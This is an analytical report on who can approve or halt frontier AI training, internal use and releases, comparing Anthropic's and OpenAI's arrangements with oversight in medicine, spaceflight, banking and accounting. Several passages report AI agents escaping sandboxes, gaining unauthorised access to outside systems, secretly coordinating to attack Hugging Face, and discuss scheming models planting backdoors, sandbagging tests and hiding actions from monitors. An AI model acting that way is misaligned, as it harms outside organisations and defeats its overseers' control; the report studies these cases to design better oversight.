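The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and hold no shares in Anthropic. They are supposed to advise the board and the company's leaders. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health. In July 2026 the trustees chose Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic needs the trustees' consent only when it relies heavily on the marginal risk argument. Otherwise the trustees can advise, read Risk Reports after approval and ask for an outside review. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong based largely on the company's charter, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

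If Anthropic's trustees learned that the company was about to release a model they considered unsafe, they could not order it to wait. They could urge the directors they elected to call a vote and, if those directors refused, replace them and try again. The new majority could then tell the chief executive to stop, or dismiss him. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. This process could take weeks, and the release might be a day away. The Trust's power is therefore much better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over one launch.

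For part of 2026, directors elected by the Trust were not a majority of sitting directors. One of the four resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The other three, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, served alongside chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so if the directors had split evenly over a release, Dario Amodei might have cast the deciding vote on his own decision. Directors don't always vote with the people who elected them, and the trustees could have filled the seat at any time. Still, the Trust's main power is to fill seats, and it left one empty for at least four months while the company was preparing to go public.

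### What the share listing changed

Anthropic kept the Trust's majority on the board when it listed its shares in November 2026. It also gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Public investors share the other 49.9%. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can presumably decide.

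These terms protect the board from outside shareholders better than an ordinary listing would. A fund that disliked a delayed release could sell its shares but could not replace the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts the company's expected proceeds from the share offering at about $117 billion after fees and expenses. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so a long pause could still hurt it badly.

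The listing did less to separate the board from management. Because the Trust controls most of the seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and can skip some of the usual requirements. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, noted that Anthropic had used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles board nominations. The company also disclosed a board safety and risk committee, which then consisted of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The committee fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025. Both members come from outside management, and the Trust appears to have chosen both. The committee could make an override practical if it receives Risk Reports before approval, which the scaling policy does not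 require.

Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. This will make it slower for anyone to take over the board.

### The dispute over the Trust

Critics doubt that the Trust could win a serious conflict. It was designed to let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change its terms without the trustees' consent, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded from this that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

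However, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version of the company's charter, found that the Trust's stock lasts until the Trust decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot strip the holder of its powers before then. loops reached a similar conclusion about the September 2026 charter and inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. The charter can protect the stock even if the agreement lets others replace the people who hold it.

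Mowshowitz concludes from the listing filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. If he is right, the executives the Trust is supposed to check could overrule it with the help of the staff who work for them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got a board decision reversed by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's would be able to help overrule the Trust by voting.

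He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The appointments lend this some support, since Shah's background is in global health, Bernanke's is in economics and another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, brought experience in law and international affairs. Being a trustee is also not clearly a full-time job, since Bernanke was a fellow at the Brookings Institution when he joined. Part-time trustees who receive a long technical report after its approval would struggle to contest it, although they can now call in outside reviewers.

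Anthropic argues that the trustees are valuable mainly because they are independent. They have no financial stake, so they can weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders, and Anthropic describes them as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The company can find technical experts more easily than people who can refuse a lucrative proposal. In its account of Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic stresses that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Control over appointments also gives influence over every decision a board can make, including ones that a safety policy did not anticipate.

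That argument is strongest over several years, because the directors the trustees choose will hire, pay and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. It does not address the objection that the Trust is too slow and too poorly informed to reverse a release.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Committee of the nonprofit's board | Outside trustees who hold a special share |
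| Power over a release | Can require safeguards or halt it | None directly, except when Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal risk argument |
| Power over directors | None of its own; the full nonprofit board appoints and removes the company's directors | Elects and removes a majority |
| Information | Briefings on tests for major releases; the chair can attend the company's board meetings | Risk Reports after approval; advance notice of a few actions |
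| Legal basis | Board resolution, contract and agreements with two states | Company charter and trust agreement |
| Known reversals of a release | None | None |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors also have different duties. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, so a director could properly treat the cost of a delay as a reason to oppose it.

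## Authority over training runs and internal use

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the agreements that protect this power do not clearly cover earlier stages. Anthropic's trustees have even less say over a model that is still in training. By the time a company proposes a release, it has trained the model for months, tested it on hacking tasks and often let its own staff use it.

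### What can go wrong before release

Frontier developers use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe how a model used inside the company can have weaker safeguards than the product customers later buy, and broader permissions, such as permission to change the company's code or run commands on its servers. Other AI systems, as well as people, may use it. The company may also apply it to AI research, where its mistakes can pass into later models. Staff may find out what it can do by using it, before the company has assessed it properly.

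Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt training data or hide back doors in its successor while appearing to work normally. A small group inside a company could also use a model far more advanced than any the public knows about to gain economic or political power. Both dangers are forecasts, but if either came true, even a perfect release review would not help, because the company might never propose a release.

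Tests at more than one company have already harmed outsiders. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from a partisan site, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Testers probably choose situations likely to make a model misbehave, so the rate of 8% of runs is a poor guide to everyday use, but it does show that testing needs its own supervision.

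Outside partners also use unreleased models. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run its pre-release models without cybersecurity safeguards. Partners' tests are neither internal use, as Stix and colleagues define it, nor an ordinary release, so a rule that covered only those two would not apply to them.

A long ban on internal use before approval would delay some of the work that makes a model safer, because staff find faults by using a model and safety researchers need the newest one to study how it misbehaves. Stix and colleagues instead propose giving staff different levels of access. Security researchers, for example, might get full use of a new model while product and sales staff get little or none.

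### Apollo Research's two bodies

The same researchers propose a separate chain of approval for internal use, with two new bodies in each company. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a model before colleagues could use it, especially for scheming and the ability to evade the company's controls. The team would also set up access restrictions and write a report.

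Stix and colleagues would send the report to an independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would make the final decision and could consult outside experts when unsure. If the board agreed to the deployment, it would write the policy on who may use the model and for what. The decision would therefore be made by people who neither produced the evidence nor work for the executive who wants the model. Nobody could use the model until the board agreed, so management would gain nothing by keeping the board waiting.

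The board's work would continue after approval. It could:

- review internal use daily
- check permissions again after a near miss
- ask the team for regular updates on models that stay in use for a long time and change along the way
- order an outside assessment

Software would flag unusual activity and could lock users out automatically. The company could also limit how much critical code a model writes on its own. Access to the logs would let the board act as a stop authority, because it would not have to rely on management alone to learn of trouble.

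Stix and colleagues offer several ways to fill the board. A company could appoint independent experts, form a group within an existing external board, or rely temporarily on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As models begin to affect national security, officials from a government agency could serve instead, and could require staff to hold security clearances. Experts chosen by the company would owe it their seats, and the Forum answers to the developers. Officials would be more independent, but they would gain direct control over who uses a very powerful private tool, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own fear of concentrated power.

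The researchers concede in a footnote that an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023. A company that adopted the scheme would need rules on who can remove members and what happens if the chief executive goes ahead against the board's decision. The board would also depend heavily on tests run by company staff. The researchers point out that a scheming model might deliberately do badly on those tests, so they want outside specialists to take part, with enough time and access to the model's reasoning.

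The scheme's board decides after training and testing, but the known incidents of 2026 took place during those stages. The scheme is also a prototype that companies would adopt voluntarily, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule giving an independent body the final say over internal use.

### Anthropic's checks on internal use

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on training runs and internal use. The company's published duties mostly apply after that decision. It has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier model, and staff can already be using the model during that time.

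Outsiders may not learn about a model used only inside a company until weeks after staff begin using it. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 described the company's models as of 15 July, when the most capable was one that only Anthropic used. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public learned this more than two weeks after that date, and could not have objected before staff began using the model.

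In November Anthropic delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The word "full" suggests that some employees already had access and the rest had to wait, much as Stix and colleagues recommend. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

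This delay is the clearest public sign that something can block internal use at Anthropic. CNA doesn't name a reviewer or say how long the delay lasted or whether a particular finding caused it. The officer may have refused, Amodei may have decided alone, or the two may have agreed from the start. To judge this check, outsiders would need to know who reviews a model before staff get it, how long the review takes and whose objection can block the model's use.

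Anthropic may now also require approval before some training runs begin. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, lists risk assessments before more powerful training runs, signed off by the Responsible Scaling Officer, among the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. This is thin evidence because it is a single line. If it is right, the officer now has a definite task at the start of a run, whereas the procedure in version 3.4 of the policy centres on periodic Risk Reports. The officer's role would still depend heavily on who decides that a planned run is "more powerful".

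### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that the episode did little tangible damage but that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more.

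Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. By then the attack had been over for a week.

OpenAI's executives could have stopped the evaluation at any time, but the company did not understand until July what its engineers had seen in May. Someone with a stronger veto would have done no better with the same information.

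It might have helped if any unexplained connection to an outside system had stopped the work automatically, with someone's approval needed to restart it. Nobody would have had to understand the traffic first, and an employee with only a suspicion would not have had to argue for halting an expensive project. Such a rule would cause false alarms, and staff would be tempted to explain connections away in order to restart, so the person who approves a restart should not be the one whose project is waiting.

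The attack was one of many incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI then used its power to stop training twice. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026) attributed the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. The pause was narrower than these headlines suggest. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest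 planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. After a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then halted other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | A model's escape from its sandbox; security and alignment concerns | A research model's limited access to the internet |
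| What stopped | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools, for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days |
| End | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August | OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced it on 23 October |
| Person named as ordering or lifting it | None | None |

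NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after the September pause, now without internet access during training.

Reports disagree on when the model escaped, so it is unclear how quickly OpenAI reacted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean that the company took 18 days to stop. The Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September, which is more likely. If that is right, OpenAI stopped work within about a day of seeing the problem, compared with two months in the summer.

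The August safeguards were evidently not enough, since the new escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company may reply that no controls are perfect, and that catching this escape early proves the value of better monitoring.

It is unknown who ordered the September pause. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI refers to itself only as "we". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the pause in an essay of 30 November. Either of them could have ordered it, as could the head of research or, conceivably, the directors. Employees who want a future run stopped cannot tell from these accounts whom to contact.

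OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It had promised to restart only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it says it first tested its defences, fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Outsiders learned of the restart 22 days later. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Anyone with the authority to stop a run relies on that monitoring, so someone independent should check the repairs before training resumes.

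### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay came before the run had started, and no incident prompted it. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the legislation would cover training and internal deployment as well as sales. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

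Anthropic used the delay to work on safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei also says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious, but a company would not normally move people off model building just for show.

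Freedom Bunker quotes an X user who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the lapse as restraint. The accusation is less plausible because Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October, before the original start date had passed, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train.

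The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day at $106.45, according to WPXI, after dipping below the listing price of $83 the week before. The market was also reacting to other news, so one day's trading proves little, but the rise weakens the claim that a listed developer cannot afford to announce a six-week delay.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also makes it important to know who can shorten the delay, because Anthropic will have a strong motive to start early if a rival releases a much better model in December.

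The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The article does not name who would make that judgement, define satisfactory progress or give a condition for shortening the delay. In his essay, Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalises them, the ordinary chain of command presumably applies, which would let Amodei, as chief executive, end the delay unless the board objects. By contrast, he needs the board's approval to change the Responsible Scaling Policy.

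The prospectus would make it a little more awkward for Anthropic to reverse the postponement quietly, because a listed company has to be careful about what it tells investors. But investors mostly want accurate information, so an announcement that training had begun early would probably satisfy them.

### The 14-day wait

Under Anthropic's other new rule, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at developing later models. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls the period experimental, and the company may lengthen it.

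The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Because the old model keeps working in the meantime, the delay to development depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays development by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The figures below are illustrations.

| Speed of research with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
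|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

The company loses almost no time when a new model is a small improvement, and it loses more as the jump between models gets larger. That supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a reaction that feeds on itself. It also means that 14 days does little to slow development at the pace METR measured in November, when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

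The rule leaves Anthropic to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", when training has ended, and whether a project counts as safety work. Many projects could be classed either way, because a better method of monitoring a model can also help to train it. If engineers keep adjusting a model after its main training, Anthropic could start the 14 days early and give later versions no wait, or restart the 14 days with each change and keep the model out of research for months.

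Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a developer, could check whether the company follows the rule. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi doubts that the developers are giving evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. To check a 14-day wait, an evaluator would need only the date training ended and a log of who then used the model and for what. These records are far less sensitive than the research itself.

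### Approving a start and holding the power to stop

Someone who approves the start of a training run has to decide before the model exists, based on earlier models, forecasts and the protections around the run. The approver has time to ask questions, and a refusal wastes little money because the company has not yet spent much. Someone with authority to stop a run can observe what the model actually does, but usually learns of it late and has to act quickly against people who have already spent a great deal.

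The power to approve a run and the power to stop it support each other if approval sets the conditions for stopping in advance. An approver could require the team to write down which events would stop the run, who watches for them at night and at weekends, and how long a shutdown takes. The team would then have to stop if one of those events occurred, and its managers could not redefine the danger after becoming attached to the run.

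The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, less time than many companies need to convene a board. Staff on duty therefore need the authority to stop a run, and several of them should be able to use it alone. Suppose each of three people has an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run. The chance that the run is stopped is 87.5% if any one of them can stop it, but 12.5% if all three must agree. If each also has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless run by mistake, at least one of them will stop about 14% of harmless runs. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, but the team can usually resume from a saved version. Restarting a run should require several people to agree.

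Drafting such rules for real training is harder, because a company may never start anything that is plainly a new run. It can continue training an existing model, apply reinforcement learning to a saved version, or resume after a pause with different safeguards. If a rule required approval for any run that uses more than 100 units of computing, a company could use 60 units, save the model, and then continue training it with 60 more. Neither step would need approval, although the resulting model would have had 120 units. The rule would have to count all the computing that went into a model, including any used for earlier models whose weights it builds on.

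Continuous training makes even that hard to apply, since there is no natural moment for a decision. Approvals could instead lapse after a set period, amount of computing or gain in ability, whichever comes first. To measure ability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to define capability thresholds, and the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Engineers can track perplexity during pretraining without special experiments. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the training that caused trouble in 2026.

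Small runs raise the opposite problem, because there are too many to review each one properly, yet their risks add up. If a company runs 1,000 small experiments a year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is 63%. Halving the risk of each experiment would lower it to 39%. A company could approve whole classes of experiment, such as those with no network connection, few tools and little computing power, and require individual approval for anything else. Automatic controls would have to enforce the limits of each class, since agents have already got around restrictions that their developers believed were in place.

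Size is a poor guide to this kind of danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, so a rule covering only training runs would not have applied to them, however low its computing threshold. Approval should also depend on what a model can reach, including outside networks, other agents and the system that scores it.

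## Required approvals in medicine, spaceflight, banking and accounting

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who can refuse to approve a model mostly get that power from the company. In several older industries, the power to refuse approval comes from law or a public agency's rules, which have been in place long enough to show how people behave under them.

### One person's veto over a batch of medicine

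A company that makes medicines in the European Union cannot sell a batch until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. The QP, a role that dates from 1975, is a scientist who usually works for the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a manufacturer to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal to hold a manufacturing authorisation.

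The QP certifies each batch in a register, confirming that the company made and checked it as the law and the marketing authorisation require. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's approval of the medicine itself, and it includes the specification that every batch must meet. Inspectors can consult the register for at least five years.

The directive also prevents a company from appointing a loyal but unqualified employee. A QP normally needs a four-year university course in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, covering twelve basic subjects from organic chemistry to toxicology. The QP also needs at least two years' experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, or less after a university course of five years or more.

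The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, requires the Qualified Person (QP) to personally ensure that the company's authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register records the result. The QP can delegate 21 other tasks, such as checking that staff have audited suppliers and investigated odd test results, but remains responsible for them. Until the QP signs, the batch of medicine must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and locks, labels or software must keep it out of saleable stock, so a QP who has doubts can block its sale simply by not signing.

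If something unexpected happens during manufacture, the QP may certify the batch only if the medicine meets its registered specifications and an investigation concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

Rabus (2020), in *The QP should decide or "lessons learned"*, recorded a 2019 discussion in which a German inspector, industry experts and other practitioners said that QPs face pressure for release from managers and from the packaging, laboratory and logistics departments. They advised QPs to ask for more data, because colleagues accept a refusal more easily when they can follow the reasoning. They also wanted the job description to state that the QP decides independently of management, though they admitted that this does not remove the pressure.

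Britain kept the role after leaving the EU. Under the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), QPs have duties to patients and regulators as well as to their employer. A QP under undue pressure can get confidential advice from a professional body, which puts them in touch with an experienced colleague. A QP who certifies a batch without ensuring that staff ran the necessary tests commits professional misconduct, even if the lapse was unintentional. The professional body can strike the QP off its register, and the regulator can remove the QP from any manufacturer's authorisation.

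Lawsuits are a weaker threat. The practitioners in Rabus's account agreed that courts hold QPs liable under private law "very, very rarely", and could recall only old cases involving blood products. They also said that the insurance that companies buy for their executives usually does not cover the QP.

The EU directive doesn't forbid a company to dismiss a qualified person (QP) it finds difficult, but the company gains little by doing so because it needs another QP before it can sell anything. It must also inform the regulator immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. By contrast, Anthropic could replace its Responsible Scaling Officer without telling anyone outside the company.

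The protection has gaps. An owner with the right qualifications can act as QP for their own company. Where a factory has several QPs, managers can take a doubtful batch to the one most willing to approve it, which weakens the veto. Under the British code, QPs on the same site should discuss significant differences in their decisions and raise unresolved ones with senior management. According to NSF-DBA, a consultancy, the plan for revising Annex 16 did not cover the QP's independence from the head of production, although the industry wanted guidance on it.

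The ECA Academy's *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked the association's members about a factory that inspectors had found in breach of manufacturing standards, where withholding the product would leave patients short of a medicine. Of the 413 respondents, 44% would be prepared to certify a batch to avoid a shortage, and 60% would do so if the medicine was critical. More than 90% thought they would have to contact the authorities first. Fewer than a quarter of the members replied, so the percentages are rough. Still, most respondents, who hold an unusually strong personal veto, wanted a public authority involved when they had to weigh one danger against another.

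The EU is replacing the directive but keeping the veto. The European Parliament gave final approval in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. The rules are expected to apply in full in late 2028, according to the National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026). In the compromise text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the QP must live and work in the EU, and a suspension covers every manufacturing authorisation concerned. The QP must also audit smaller sites that make medicines under a central factory's supervision, and the factory must provide the resources this requires.

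There is little evidence that requiring a named person to approve each batch makes medicines safer. American rules give the power to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit rather than a named individual, and American medicines are not obviously worse made. Citeline's *PIC/S Wants To Know* reports that an international association of 54 inspectorates rejected the EU's named-person requirement years ago and later consulted on adopting it, so regulators have not always agreed that it is necessary.

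### Objections that managers overruled at NASA

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger did not require a certificate from the engineers who objected to it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and wanted a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers disputed their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers left the conference call to confer. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its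 crew of seven.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident reported in June 1986 that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. The written approval NASA wanted had reached them without the objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the launch poll, in which one "no-go" from any station holds a rocket, as a model of the power to refuse. The poll did not stop the Challenger launch, because the engineers who objected had no station in it.

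Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests, and Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

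The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A manager who wanted an exception would therefore need consent from someone who gained nothing from launching on time.

NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and crew health. Under its *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or lodge a formal dissent. Both sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. An unresolved dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. A project manager may go ahead at risk while a dispute with a technical authority continues,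 but must inform the level above. Where a decision endangers human life, the people who will take the risk, or their representatives, must also consent.

NASA faced such a dispute in June 2006, when its chief engineer and head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the next flight of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them and overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if debris damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't settle who was right. Unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision knew who disagreed and why.

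The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that the reforms made it safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Independent risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer measures how much the bank could lose, and the officer's staff check that traders and lenders stay within limits. Profitable business often looks safe until it fails, so the officer regularly has to oppose colleagues who earn more money for the bank.

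Regulators have tried to protect the position of banks' risk officers. EU Directive 2013/36/EU gives a bank's head of risk direct access to the directors who supervise management, and the bank can't remove that person without those directors' prior approval. Under a 2014 Federal Reserve rule, the risk officer of a large American bank reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advises in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that the risk officer should not hold another senior executive post. Applied to Anthropic, that principle would have prevented Jared Kaplan from becoming Responsible Scaling Officer while he was chief science officer.

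In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether strong risk officers reduce risk at large American bank holding companies, the groups that own banks. An early version covered the 74 largest listed groups, and the published version covers 1995 to 2010. They used public filings to build an index for each group, based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

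During the 2008 financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk, meaning their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the longer period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

The study doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. The study partly addresses this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in caution between banks. But it can't fully rule out that a bank became more cautious for another reason, such as a new chief executive who wanted less risk and promoted the risk officer as a result. The index also doesn't show which of its components matters most.

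Appointing a chief risk officer does not seem to help on its own. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks expanded their holdings of risky new derivatives after creating the post. One of their explanations is that other managers felt less responsible for risk once it was someone else's job. The two studies are compatible because the first measured the officer's standing in the bank, while the second measured whether the post existed.

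A company can also leave the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds, and it failed in March 2023. The vacancy didn't cause the losses, but the bank could keep operating without a chief risk officer, whereas a European drugmaker without a QP could not have released any new batches for sale during those eight months.

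### Chief executives who sign the accounts

After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to twenty.

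The chief executive of a large company can't check thousands of ledgers, so many companies collect sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign for their own parts of the accounts. The sub-certifications reveal problems before the chief executive signs. They also help the chief executive argue later that he or she relied on others in good faith.

Researchers disagree about how much investors value the signatures. In summer 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no sign that the market reacted to these certifications. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified the accounts. Banks' accounts are especially hard for outsiders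 to judge, which may explain the difference.

Executives' behaviour did change after the act. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates more and more until 2002, and much less afterwards. But they increasingly raised their reported profits by changing the business itself, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward or cutting research spending. The accounts then reported the sales and spending accurately, so an executive could certify them truthfully. The study can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of the act's other rules or the alarm over Enron.

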